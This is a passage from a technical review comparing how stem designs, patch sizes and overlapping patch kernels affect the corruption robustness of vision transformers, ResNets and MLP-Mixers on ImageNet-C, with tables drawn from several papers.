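*Robust Principles* (2023) tested a 4×4 patchify stem and a convolutional stem with postponed downsampling in ResNet-50, measuring adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Both stems beat the ResNet baseline. The convolutional stem was clearly the better of the two, which the paper attributes to its gentler downsampling and overlapping kernels.

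This finding and the result on corrupted images can both be right, although one seems to reverse the other. The adversarial experiment stopped at p = 4, where patches did not help on ImageNet-C either. An attacker also chooses adversarial changes to exploit a particular network, while fog and sensor noise do not depend on the network.

*E-ConvNeXt* (2025) reversed Liu and colleagues' change by putting a ResNet-style stem into a ConvNeXt variant. This raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and added 0.5 billion FLOPs. Combining the ResNet-style stem with a patchify layer raised clean accuracy by another 0.1 points without adding more FLOPs. It is unclear how much of the first gain would remain at equal compute.

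The closest later work on image corruption is *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), which studies architecture under Gaussian noise alone because ImageNet-C mixes many kinds of corruption. Larger stem kernels and smaller input images both improved robustness. Its analysis predicts that the noise energy leaving the stem falls with the square of the kernel's width. A 16×16 patchify stem has a far wider kernel than the 3×3 convolutions of the alternative stem, so the prediction agrees in direction with the results of Wang and colleagues. However, it covers only one of the 15 corruption types, and there are no separate noise figures for their networks to check it against.

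## Stem replacement experiments in vision transformers

In the ResNet experiments, 16×16 patches lowered corruption error and overlapping convolutions did little. In vision transformers, by contrast, networks with overlapping stems do better on ImageNet-C than networks with the patchify stem. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. In 2021, Mao and colleagues compared three stems in a very small transformer. Tian and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2022, widened the patch kernel in larger transformers.

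### Three embeddings in DeiT-Ti

Mao and colleagues started from DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, which has 12 transformer blocks, 192 channels and needs 1.3 billion FLOPs. They tried three ways of turning the image into tokens:

- The linear embedding is the usual patchify stem, with 16×16 patches and 192 output channels.
- The convolutional embedding comes from CeiT, another transformer of 2021. It starts like a narrow ResNet stem, with a 7×7 convolution at stride 2 and a 3×3 max pool at stride 2, and then applies a 4×4 patchify layer to the resulting 56×56 grid. Each token depends on a block of the image 23 pixels wide and shares 7 of those columns with its neighbour.
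- The tokens-to-token embedding comes from T2T-ViT, also of 2021. It takes overlapping 7×7 windows at stride 4, which gives 3,136 tokens, and a small transformer layer lets these exchange information. The module then puts the tokens back in their grid and joins each 3×3 neighbourhood into one longer vector, at stride 2, leaving 784 tokens. After another transformer layer and another 3×3 merge there are 196. The windows alone would cover 31 pixels, as in the convolutional stem of Xiao and colleagues, but the attention layers give every token access to the whole image.

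| Embedding | Clean accuracy | Normalised mCE | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under a multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 72.2% | 71.1 | 22.3% | 6.2% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 69.2 | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Tokens-to-token | 74.9% | 69.6 | 25.4% | 4.7% |

Mao and colleagues judged components mainly by robustness to a one-step adversarial attack, and the tokens-to-token embedding is the best of the three by that measure. On ImageNet-C it is 0.4 points behind the convolutional embedding. They don't estimate the variation between training runs, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

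Both alternatives improve clean accuracy about as much as corrupted accuracy, or more, so neither result is good evidence of a special resistance to corruption. At the DeiT-S conversion rate, the convolutional stem's 1.9-point improvement in normalised mCE corresponds to about 1.5 points of plain corruption error, and its clean error fell by 1.4 points. The tokens-to-token embedding gained 2.7 points on clean images and only about 1.2 on corrupted ones.

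A further problem is that Mao and colleagues do not report compute for the three variants. The tokens-to-token embedding must need considerably more, since attention over 3,136 tokens compares 9.8 million pairs, 256 times as many as attention over 196 tokens. One complete T2T-ViT model needs 6.1 billion FLOPs, while DeiT-S, with slightly more parameters, needs 4.6 billion. Mao and colleagues chose the convolutional stem for their own network, the Robust Vision Transformer, to avoid this extra compute.

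The stem was also one of the less important components they tested. Adding a convolution to the feed-forward layers, which otherwise process each token separately, lowered the normalised mCE of DeiT-Ti from 71.1 to 65.0, about three times the reduction from the convolutional stem.

### Starting on a finer grid

Mao and colleagues also varied the grid sizes in DeiT-Ti, which runs all 12 of its blocks on a 14×14 grid. They moved some blocks to finer or coarser grids, with 2×2 pooling between stages, and kept the total at 12. The experiment is relevant to patch size because a network's starting grid determines it.

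| Patch size | Blocks at 56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | Normalised mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0, 0, 12, 0 | 1.3 | 72.2% | 71.1 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 10, 0 | 1.5 | 73.8% | 76.4 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 8, 0 | 3.4 | 73.4% | 76.8 |
| 16 | 0, 0, 10, 2 | 1.2 | 74.8% | 66.9 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 8, 2 | 1.4 | 76.4% | 71.5 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 6, 2 | 3.4 | 76.4% | 71.6 |

Reducing the patch size from p = 16 to p = 8 raises normalised mCE by 5.3 points in the networks that end at 14×14 and by 4.6 points in those that end at 7×7. In both cases, the smaller patches also increase compute and raise clean accuracy by 1.6 points, both of which would normally lower corruption error.

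Mao and colleagues conclude that a transformer becomes less robust as it contains more blocks at high resolution. This fits the one-step attack results fairly well, with accuracies of 22.3%, 22.0% and 17.0% in the first three networks, but it fits the ImageNet-C results less well. On ImageNet-C, nearly all the loss of robustness occurs between p = 16 and p = 8, and going from p = 8 to p = 4 adds at most 0.4 points.

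The finer stages are also narrower, with 96 channels at 28×28 and 48 at 56×56. The patch embedding therefore compresses its input fourfold at p = 16, twofold at p = 8 and not at all at p = 4. The ResNets of Wang, Bai and colleagues had the same pattern, with the strongest compression in the networks that were most robust to corruption. The two experiments gave consistent results for patch size, although one used attention and the other convolutions.

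Accuracy improves, however, on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. As the patches shrink, it rises from 7.3% to 8.2% and then 9.0% in the first three networks, and from 8.8% to 10.3% and then 11.2% in the others.

### Wider patch kernels in DeiT and Swin

Tian, Wu and colleagues tested overlap more directly in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, first released as a preprint in April 2022. The version in *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia*, titled *The Role of ViT Design and Training in Robustness To Common Corruptions*, cites work from 2024, so it dates from that year or later.

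Tian and colleagues started from a large difference between two versions of PVT, the pyramid vision transformer, which works on progressively coarser grids. At the largest size, the second version scores 13.96 points lower in normalised mCE than the first. The second version introduced overlapping patch embeddings and convolutions in the feed-forward layers, and they tried each of these changes in DeiT-S and in Swin.

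Swin is another transformer with several stages. It starts with a 56×56 grid of tokens and computes attention only within small windows, which shift position from one layer to the next. Swin-T is about the size of DeiT-S, and Swin-B is about the size of DeiT-B.

The experiments used the overlapping patch embedding with up to six extra pixels (k) on each side of the patch. The next table combines numbers from both versions of the paper.

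| Network | k | Kernel | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | Normalised mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0 | 16×16 | 4.61 | 79.83% | 54.60 |
| DeiT-S | 1 | 18×18 | 4.62 | 80.45% | 52.40 |
| DeiT-S | 2 | 20×20 | 4.64 | 80.40% | 53.10 |
| DeiT-S | 4 | 24×24 | 4.68 | 79.77% | 52.94 |
| Swin-T | 0 | 4×4 | 4.51 | 81.16% | 61.96 |
| Swin-T | 1 | 6×6 | 4.53 | 81.61% | 57.74 |
| Swin-T | 2 | 8×8 | 4.55 | 81.59% | 57.54 |
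| Swin-T | 4 | 12×12 | 4.62 | 81.52% | 56.11 |
| Swin-T | 6 | 16×16 | 4.73 | 81.32% | 56.88 |
| Swin-B | 0 | 4×4 | 15.46 | 83.42% | 54.45 |
| Swin-B | 1 | 6×6 | 15.49 | 83.42% | 51.60 |
| Swin-B | 2 | 8×8 | 15.53 | 83.11% | 51.68 |
| Swin-B | 4 | 12×12 | 15.62 | 83.25% | 50.97 |
| Swin-B | 6 | 16×16 | 15.76 | 83.12% | 50.43 |

Every widened network has a lower normalised mCE than its baseline, by 1.5 to 2.2 points in DeiT-S, 4.2 to 5.9 in Swin-T and 2.8 to 4.0 in Swin-B. Widening adds at most 5% to the compute. Clean accuracy changes by −0.3 to +0.6 points. It never rises in Swin-B, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the lower normalised mCE there.

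A small overlap gives most of the improvement. A one-pixel border (k = 1) does at least as well as a four-pixel border in DeiT-S, and gives about 70% of the best improvement in both Swin models. Because each configuration was run only once, the differences among the wider kernels are hard to interpret.

The kernel sizes for Swin in this table are not the ones that the paper implies. Both versions state that the patch size was 16 in DeiT and Swin alike, but Swin ordinarily has 4×4 patches. The FLOPs show which is right. With N tokens and C output channels, widening the kernel should add

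$$\Delta = 3NC\left[(p+2k)^2 - p^2\right]$$

operations. Swin-T has 96 channels in its first stage. For k = 4, the formula gives 116 million operations if p = 4 (3,136 tokens) and 18 million if p = 16 (196 tokens). The reported increase is 0.11 billion, so the patches were 4 pixels wide. The same calculation for DeiT-S gives 72 million with p = 16, against a reported 0.07 billion.

This correction makes the Swin results more informative. At k = 6, Swin has a 16×16 kernel, as wide as DeiT's patchify stem, but its grid is four times finer on each side. Swin-T then scores 56.88 and DeiT-S scores 54.60, which narrows the gap from 7.4 points to 2.3. Swin-B at k = 6 scores 50.43, and Tian and colleagues list DeiT-B at 48.52, so that gap shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.9. Changing only the first layer removes about two thirds of Swin's disadvantage at both model sizes.

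### Where the baselines came from

Tian and colleagues trained the widened networks from scratch for 300 epochs. They do not state where the k = 0 figures came from, but the DeiT-S baseline is almost certainly the released checkpoint, because its clean accuracy and normalised mCE match, to two decimal places, the starting point of fine-tuning experiments that began from the official weights. The Swin-T, Swin-B and first-generation PVT figures also match those of Mao and colleagues to within rounding, as expected if both groups scored the same released models.

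The overlap experiments therefore compare new training runs with another group's. This could matter because training alone can shift the score as much as overlap does. When Tian and colleagues trained the released DeiT-S for another 300 epochs without changing its design, its normalised mCE fell to 52.24, lower than with any of the wider kernels.

There is some indirect reassurance in another part of the journal version. To study data augmentation, Tian and colleagues retrained ordinary, non-overlapping networks with one augmentation missing each time. Some of these augmentations made almost no difference, and the runs without them serve as a rough control:

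- DeiT-S without random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, scores 54.55. Without repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image in one batch, it scores 54.72. The released model scores 54.60.
- Swin-T without random erasing scores 61.40, and the released model 61.96.

Models retrained by the same group evidently match the released ones quite closely. Training the k = 0 networks alongside the others would have been better, but most of the reported gain probably comes from the wider kernel. Swin-B has no similar control.

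Swin-T's baseline results on ImageNet-C differ between two sources, and the discrepancy is unexplained. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* reports a normalised mCE of 59.6 and an accuracy of 55.4%, while the preprint by Tian and colleagues reports 61.96 and 51.59%. The 3.8-point accuracy gap is almost as large as the 4.5 points that Swin-T gained from its best kernel. Differences in training runs or image preparation could explain it.

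The two versions of the paper also describe the training differently. According to the preprint, all the networks were trained with DeiT's augmentations, but according to the journal version, each type of network kept its own. Both versions give the same results for DeiT-S and Swin-T. The journal version is more likely to be correct, since its augmentation study removes repeated augmentation from DeiT-S and has no such run for Swin-T.

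### Removing overlap from CvT and PVTv2

Tian and colleagues also removed overlap from networks designed with it. Without overlap, CvT-13, a transformer that uses convolutions to prepare the inputs to attention, falls from 81.40% to 80.00% in clean accuracy, and its normalised mCE rises from 57.24 to 64.99. This 7.75-point rise is the largest effect of overlap in the paper, but clean accuracy also changes by 1.4 points.

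The original PVTv2-B1, a small second-generation PVT, scores 62.65. Removing either the overlap or the convolutions in the feed-forward layers raised the score, to 63.46 in one case and 67.14 in the other. Removing the overlap therefore added at least 0.8 points.

These results help with the question of the baselines. The original PVTv2-B1 has the same scores in the ablation as in the paper's survey of existing models, so it too is probably a released checkpoint. If something in Tian and colleagues' own training lowered corruption error, it would exaggerate the benefit of overlap in DeiT and Swin, where the new networks have overlap, and understate it in PVTv2-B1, where the new network lacks overlap. The networks with overlap had lower corruption error in both cases.

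However, the CvT and PVTv2 experiments may not test the stem alone. Both networks use overlapping embeddings at the start of every stage, and Tian and colleagues do not specify whether they removed the overlap from every stage. If they did, part of the effect comes from later layers.

### The 12.68-point headline

The most prominent architectural result in the journal version is a 12.68 reduction in the normalised mCE of Swin-B from combining overlap with convolutional feed-forward layers. This figure appears in the introduction, the text on combined designs and the table of results, but it is wrong. The paper's own tables give 54.45 for the original Swin-B and 47.25 for the modified one, a reduction of 7.20.

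The error probably comes from using the wrong column in the subtraction. Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet-3DCC, a benchmark of corruptions that take the three-dimensional scene into account, is 59.93%, and 59.93 minus 47.25 is 12.68. Mao and colleagues list Swin-B at 54.4, which supports the smaller figure.

Two other figures in the text need small corrections. The best Swin-T result is a fall of 5.85 points, as in the preprint's introduction, not 5.96. The combined changes lower DeiT-S by 2.31 points in the journal version's table. The text has 2.41, which was the preprint's result for a slightly different network. None of these errors changes the direction of the findings, but quoting 12.68 overstates the Swin-B result by three quarters.

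### Overlap in networks that already mix neighbouring tokens

The combined experiments also show how much overlap helps once the network has another way to share information between neighbouring patches. Tian and colleagues put a depthwise convolution in the feed-forward layers, where it combines each token with the tokens around it. The table shows how much overlap lowers normalised mCE without and with that convolution.

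| Network | k | Ordinary feed-forward layers | Convolutional feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 2 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| Swin-T | 4 | 5.85 | 1.18 |
| Swin-B | 4 | 3.48 | 1.11 |

The convolutional layers are the stronger of the two changes when used alone. They reduce corruption error by 2.19, 6.68 and 6.09 points and add only about 1% to the compute. When they are present, overlap loses most of its benefit in all three networks and has no measurable benefit in DeiT-S. Similarly, in ResNets, large patches helped much less when the later layers had large kernels. In both kinds of network, the gain from a stem change depends heavily on what the later layers can already do.

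It also limits the practical value of the overlap result. An overlapping stem would probably improve a transformer with convolutions in its blocks by about one point at most.

### Which corruptions improve

Tian and colleagues break down the DeiT-S results by corruption type, which Wang, Bai and colleagues did not do for their ResNets. The journal version labels the values as error rates, but the baseline's 15 values average exactly 54.60, so they are CE scores on the normalised scale. The table shows how much the scores fall with overlap.

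| Corruption | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (mean of three) | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Blur (mean of four) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weather (mean of four) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Elastic distortion | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Pixelation | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| JPEG compression | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The gains on pixelation, JPEG compression and noise are similar at all three widths. Those on blur and weather are smaller and vary more. The gain on fog, for example, is 2.7 points at k = 1, zero at k = 2 and 2.8 points at k = 4, which looks like variation between runs. Results on elastic distortion get slightly worse at every width.

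Pixelation and JPEG compression, two of the 15 corruption types, account for between 34% and 43% of the total improvement. Both leave a regular pattern of square blocks on the image. Adding the three types of noise raises the share to between 61% and 73%. The average fall of about two points therefore comes mostly from large improvements on a few corruptions, with very little improvement on most of the others. The effect of overlap in DeiT-S might be hard to detect on a different mix of corruptions, such as one dominated by blur and snow.

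### Other stem changes in transformers

FAN, the network in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, comes in a pure transformer version and a hybrid version whose first two stages are convolutional blocks from ConvNeXt. The hybrids differ from the pure transformers in much more than the stem, and they use more compute.

| Size | FLOPs, transformer and hybrid (billions) | Clean accuracy, transformer and hybrid | Normalised mCE, transformer and hybrid |
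|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.3, 6.7 | 82.5%, 83.6% | 47.7, 47.8 |
| Base | 10.4, 11.3 | 83.6%, 83.9% | 44.4, 45.2 |
| Large | 15.8, 16.9 | 83.9%, 84.3% | 43.3, 43.0 |

Convolutional early stages improve clean accuracy at every size and leave corruption error about the same. If the hybrids kept ConvNeXt's 4×4 patchify stem, they also start on a finer grid. Based on the stage experiment of Mao and colleagues, the finer grid could have cancelled a benefit from the convolutions.

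Several stem studies have measured only clean accuracy. In *Convolutional Embedding Makes Hierarchical Vision Transformer Stronger*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) put stacks of convolutions at the start of every stage of Swin, PVT, CvT and CSWin. They removed some transformer blocks to keep compute roughly constant, and clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Most of the benefit in their own network came from the stem, since accuracy was 80.1% with transformer blocks in place of all the convolutional embeddings, 82.3% with convolutions only in the stem, and 82.7% with convolutions at every stage.

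*Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) introduces a hierarchical MLP stem, which starts with small pieces of each patch and merges them in steps, using linear layers with a non-linear function between them. Information never crosses from one 16×16 patch to another. The stem has the depth and gradual downsampling of a convolutional stem but not the overlap, so measuring its corruption error would show whether overlap or gradual downsampling matters. The paper compares stems by top-1 accuracy.

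*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) keeps the patch embedding's window unchanged but adds a normalisation step intended to help with corrupted images. The paper compares networks fine-tuned after ImageNet pretraining, so its scores are not comparable with the ImageNet-C results for DeiT and Swin.

### The conflict with the ResNet experiments

Overall, overlapping patches did better in the transformer experiments, while non-overlapping patches did better in the ResNet experiments. This disagreement depends on the grid, so it is narrower than it sounds. The next table gives the main comparisons on the plain scale.

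| Starting grid | Network and overlapping stem | Corruption error compared with the patchify stem |
|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | Four ResNet variants, ResNet stem | 0.7 points lower on average |
| 56×56 | Swin-T, k = 1 to 4 | 3.2 to 4.5 points lower |
| 14×14 | Four ResNet variants, convolutional stem | 4.3 points higher on average |
| 14×14 | DeiT-S, k = 1 to 4 | 1.2 to 1.7 points lower |
| 14×14 | DeiT-Ti, convolutional embedding | about 1.5 points lower |

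On the 56×56 grid, overlap is at least as good as 4×4 patches in both kinds of network. The real conflict is on the 14×14 grid, and several differences in design could account for it:

- The overlapping stems are different things. Tian and colleagues enlarged one linear kernel from 16×16 to at most 24×24. Wang, Bai and colleagues replaced a 16×16 kernel with a stack of 3×3 convolutions.
- In a ResNet, large patches widen the region that the early layers cover. In DeiT every block already covers the whole image, so large patches have no such benefit to offer.
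- The ResNet variants probably compress each 16×16 patch to 96 numbers, while DeiT-S keeps 384 and DeiT-Ti 192.
- The ResNets with a convolutional stem had higher clean accuracy than those with patches, and probably slightly fewer blocks. DeiT-S stayed the same apart from its patch kernel.
- Wang, Bai and colleagues trained all their stems with one recipe. Tian and colleagues relied on released models for comparison.

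The difference between the stems seems the most promising of these. Nearly all the results fit the idea that a wide first kernel helps, whether or not it overlaps its neighbours. The 16×16 patchify stem beats 3×3 convolutions in ResNets, Swin improves when its 4×4 kernel grows, and DeiT-Ti gets worse when its patches shrink. The exception is the convolutional embedding of Mao and colleagues, which starts with a 7×7 kernel and still beats 16×16 patches, but its higher clean accuracy could account for that.

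The matched transformers of Xiao and colleagues, which start with either a 16×16 or a 3×3 kernel, would be a good test of whether kernel width is what matters. If it is, the 3×3 convolutional version should lose some or all of its lead of about one point when both are scored on ImageNet-C.

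## Patch size and corruption error across released models

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far in order to test a particular stem. Many other networks are publicly released, so anyone can score them on ImageNet-C. Their patches are 4 to 32 pixels wide.

Comparing released models can show whether corruption error tends to rise or fall with patch size. A single counterexample can also refute a strong claim, such as that low corruption error requires large patches. But these comparisons usually can't show how much patch size itself affects the error, because models that differ in patch size tend to differ in architecture, training data and recipe too. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, admit that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

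Those other factors can have very large effects. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) scored 20 pretrained models on ImageNet-C. It reports plain corruption error, but over 19 corruption types and only at severities 2 and 5, so its figures are higher than usual (47.8% for DeiT-S, against 42.8% on the standard plain scale). ViT-B and DeiT-B share an architecture and have 86 million parameters each, but their errors are 58.6% and 42.3%. Most of that 16-point gap must come from training.

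The most useful comparisons are between models that share an architecture and training recipe but differ in patch size, although these models also differ in compute.

### ViT-B and ViT-L with 32- and 16-pixel patches

Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained pairs of this kind from the developers of ViT. The pairs cover two model sizes, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L (307 million parameters), and three training sets: ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million), and JFT-300M, a Google collection (300 million). The developers fine-tuned all the pretrained models on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better, and the ImageNet-C figures are averages over 19 corruption types.

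| Training data | Model | Clean, p = 32 | Clean, p = 16 | Change | ImageNet-C, p = 32 | ImageNet-C, p = 16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | ViT-B | 73.37% | 77.91% | +4.54 | 48.77% | 52.22% | +3.45 |
| ImageNet alone | ViT-L | 71.18% | 76.50% | +5.32 | 47.73% | 49.31% | +1.58 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B | 81.27% | 83.98% | +2.71 | 62.79% | 65.83% | +3.04 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L | 81.03% | 85.12% | +4.09 | 65.05% | 70.03% | +4.98 |
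| JFT-300M | ViT-B | 80.72% | 84.14% | +3.42 | 62.76% | 67.70% | +4.94 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L | 84.40% | 87.13% | +2.73 | 70.94% | 76.08% | +5.14 |

Smaller patches do better in all six pairs, on both clean and corrupted images. In the ResNets of Wang, Bai and colleagues, however, larger patches lowered corruption error. The two findings need not conflict, because those ResNets all used about the same compute, while here the model with 16-pixel patches processes four times as many tokens as the one with 32-pixel patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe smaller patches as a way to use more computation. Model size can also matter more than patch size. For example, after JFT-300M pretraining, ViT-L/32 is more accurate on corrupted images than ViT-B/16.

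The gains from smaller patches vary with the amount of training data. With ImageNet alone, ViT-L gains 5.3 points on clean images and 1.6 on corrupted ones. With JFT-300M, the gains are 2.7 and 5.1. All four pretrained pairs gain more on corrupted images than on clean ones, which could suggest that small patches give a special resistance to corruption once a network has been trained on enough data.

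That reading depends on measuring the gains in percentage points. A network that makes many errors on corrupted images has more points to gain there. ViT-L/32 with JFT-300M misclassifies 15.6% of clean images and 29.1% of corrupted ones. Moving to 16-pixel patches removes 17.5% of the clean errors and 17.7% of the corrupted errors, nearly the same proportion. In the other five pairs, corrupted errors fall by a smaller proportion than clean errors. The gap is largest for ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone, where corrupted errors fall by 3.0% and clean errors by 18.5%.

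For both model sizes, however the gains are counted, each increase in training data raises the gain from smaller patches on corrupted images relative to the gain on clean ones. Small patches seem to need a lot of data before their advantage carries over to corrupted images.

ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone is the extreme case, and it probably overfits, since it is less accurate than the smaller ViT-B on both clean and corrupted images at both patch sizes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Going from 32- to 16-pixel patches cut this ViT-L's accuracy at naming the shape from 41.1% to 23.3%. The other five pairs lost between 1.9 and 10.0 points. In every pair, the model with smaller patches thus relied more on texture but was more accurate on ImageNet-C. The convolutional stem in ResNets had already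 shown that reliance on shape and accuracy on corrupted images do not always change together.

Larger patches were clearly weaker against shifts and rotations. In this test, an attacker could choose among 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, and the model failed if any of them caused an error. ViTs with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets, while those with 16-pixel patches lost about as much. ImageNet-C doesn't include shifts or rotations as separate corruptions, so this result is only indirect evidence about performance on it.

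Most of these models enlarge their input to 384×384, so patches of the two sizes are only about 19 and 9 pixels wide in the stored corrupted image. The comparison is therefore closer to one between 16- and 8-pixel patches at the usual resolution.

The enlargement probably also affects clean and corrupted images differently. Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized clean images without cropping them, and the average ImageNet photograph is about 490×430 pixels, so a clean input at 384×384 contains detail that a corrupted image enlarged from 224×224 lacks. Some of the gain from smaller patches on clean images may come from this extra detail, which would make the gain on corrupted images look smaller by comparison.

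### Patches down to 8 pixels, with two ways of training

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets Without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, avoid the resizing problem by using 224×224 inputs throughout, and they cover more patch sizes. They trained their networks from scratch on ImageNet with only basic augmentation, and for each model size they kept the number of layers and the width the same across patch sizes. This makes their results closer to an experiment on patch size than to a survey of released models, although compute still varies.

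Their main subject is an optimisation method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training looks for weights w at which the training loss L is low. SAM looks for weights whose surroundings also have low loss, out to a radius ρ:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact point of highest loss in the neighbourhood would take too much computation, so SAM takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient where that step ends and uses it to update the original weights. Each update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

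Chen and colleagues report the SAM results with their improvement over ordinary training, so subtracting the improvement gives the results for ordinary training. They also trained MLP-Mixers, which have ViT's patchify stem but exchange information between patches through fixed learned weights instead of attention. The ImageNet-C figures are again accuracies averaged over 19 corruption types.

| Model | p | Clean, ordinary | ImageNet-C, ordinary | Clean, SAM | ImageNet-C, SAM |
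|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 32 | 68.4% | 43.3% | 70.5% | 46.2% |
| ViT-S | 16 | 74.4% | 46.5% | 78.1% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S | 14 | 74.8% | 47.2% | 78.8% | 54.2% |
| ViT-S | 8 | 76.0% | 47.1% | 81.3% | 55.6% |
| ViT-B | 32 | 69.5% | 44.0% | 73.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B | 16 | 74.6% | 46.6% | 79.9% | 56.5% |
| Mixer-S | 32 | 63.9% | 35.2% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| Mixer-S | 16 | 68.8% | 35.6% | 72.9% | 42.0% |
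| Mixer-S | 8 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 75.9% | 42.4% |
| Mixer-B | 32 | 62.5% | 33.8% | 72.4% | 46.2% |
| Mixer-B | 16 | 66.4% | 33.8% | 77.4% | 48.8% |
| Mixer-B | 8 | 68.6% | 32.0% | 79.0% | 48.9% |

Reducing the ViTs' patch size from 32 to 16 pixels lowers error under both kinds of training. The improvement is always smaller on ImageNet-C than on clean images, as it is for the models of Bhojanapalli and colleagues that were trained only on ImageNet.

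Under ordinary training, reducing the patch size below 16 pixels barely improves accuracy on corrupted images. ViT-S is as accurate on these images with 14-pixel patches as with 8-pixel ones, despite a 1.2-point difference on clean images. With SAM, ViT-S/8 is more accurate than ViT-S/14 by 1.4 points on corrupted images and 2.5 points on clean ones. Using 8-pixel patches instead of 14-pixel ones also reduces the speed from 1,234 to 333 images per second on each processor core.

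The Mixer results show that corruption error cannot be reliably inferred from clean accuracy. Under ordinary training, reducing Mixer-B's patches from 32 to 8 pixels raises clean accuracy by 6.1 points but lowers ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.8. When Chen and colleagues trained Mixer-B on adversarial images without SAM, reducing the patches from 32 to 16 pixels raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.5. With SAM, the smaller patches raise ImageNet-C accuracy in both cases, although Mixer-B/8 is only 0.1 points ahead of Mixer-B/16 on ImageNet-C in the main experiment.

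SAM helps more as the patches get smaller. For ViT-S, it adds 2.9 points of ImageNet-C accuracy at p = 32, 6.5 at p = 16, 7.0 at p = 14 and 8.5 at p = 8. This is consistent with the larger ViTs, where small patches help more on corrupted images when there is more pretraining data. SAM and more data work very differently, but both help prevent overfitting. A plausible explanation is that small patches let a network fit details of the training images that corruption destroys.

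The stem seems to be part of the training problem. Chen and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves as each part of ViT-B/16 changes, and the patch embedding had the highest value, 300. Training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduced it to 3.8. Xiao and colleagues had found, using a different method, that the patchify stem makes transformers hard to train. If a stem trains badly, the model's results could well be a misleading guide to what its patch size can achieve.

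Chen and colleagues used a larger SAM radius for models with smaller patches. For ViT-S, the radius rises from 0.05 at p = 32 to 0.15 at p = 8. Choosing a suitable radius for each network is reasonable, but it means that the radius changes down each SAM column along with patch size.

Two hybrid networks place a ResNet-50 before the transformer, which then receives convolutional features instead of pixels. With ordinary training, the small hybrid reaches 79.8% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% on ImageNet-C, compared with 74.4% and 46.5% for ViT-S/16. SAM adds 3.8 points on ImageNet-C to the hybrid and 6.5 to the plain transformer. These results provide little evidence about stems in particular, because a whole ResNet-50 adds about 12 million parameters and does much more processing than any stem, though they resemble the easier training that convolutional stems bring.

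None of these ViTs does clearly worse on ImageNet-C with smaller patches. But in Mao and colleagues' stage experiment, halving the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels raised normalised mCE by about 5 points. Their networks also had narrower layers on the finer grid, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the width at 384 channels, so the narrow early layers may have caused at least some of the increase.

### Transformers and ConvNeXt with 4-pixel patches

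Swin, PVT and ConvNeXt all start with 4-pixel patches and reduce the grid in later stages, while DeiT uses 16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid throughout. The next table compares the models' corruption error on the normalised scale, where lower is better. The transformer figures come from Mao and colleagues.

| Model | p | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | Normalised mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
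| PVT-Tiny | 4 | 1.9 | 75.0% | 79.6 |
| DeiT-Ti | 16 | 1.3 | 72.2% | 71.1 |
| PVT-Small | 4 | 3.8 | 79.9% | 66.9 |
| Swin-T | 4 | 4.5 | 81.2% | 62.0 |
| DeiT-S | 16 | 4.6 | 79.9% | 54.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4 | 4.5 | 82.1% | 53.2 |
| PVT-Large | 4 | 9.8 | 81.7% | 59.8 |
| Swin-B | 4 | 15.4 | 83.4% | 54.4 |
| DeiT-B | 16 | 17.6 | 82.0% | 48.5 |

ConvNeXt-T weakens what would otherwise look like a strong case for large patches. DeiT has a normalised mCE 5.9 to 12.3 points lower than the PVT or Swin model nearest to it in size. The 12.3-point gap is between DeiT-S and PVT-Small, which have the same clean accuracy, so better performance on clean images does not explain it. PVT-Tiny's normalised mCE is 8.5 points higher than DeiT-Ti's, although PVT-Tiny has higher clean accuracy and uses more compute.

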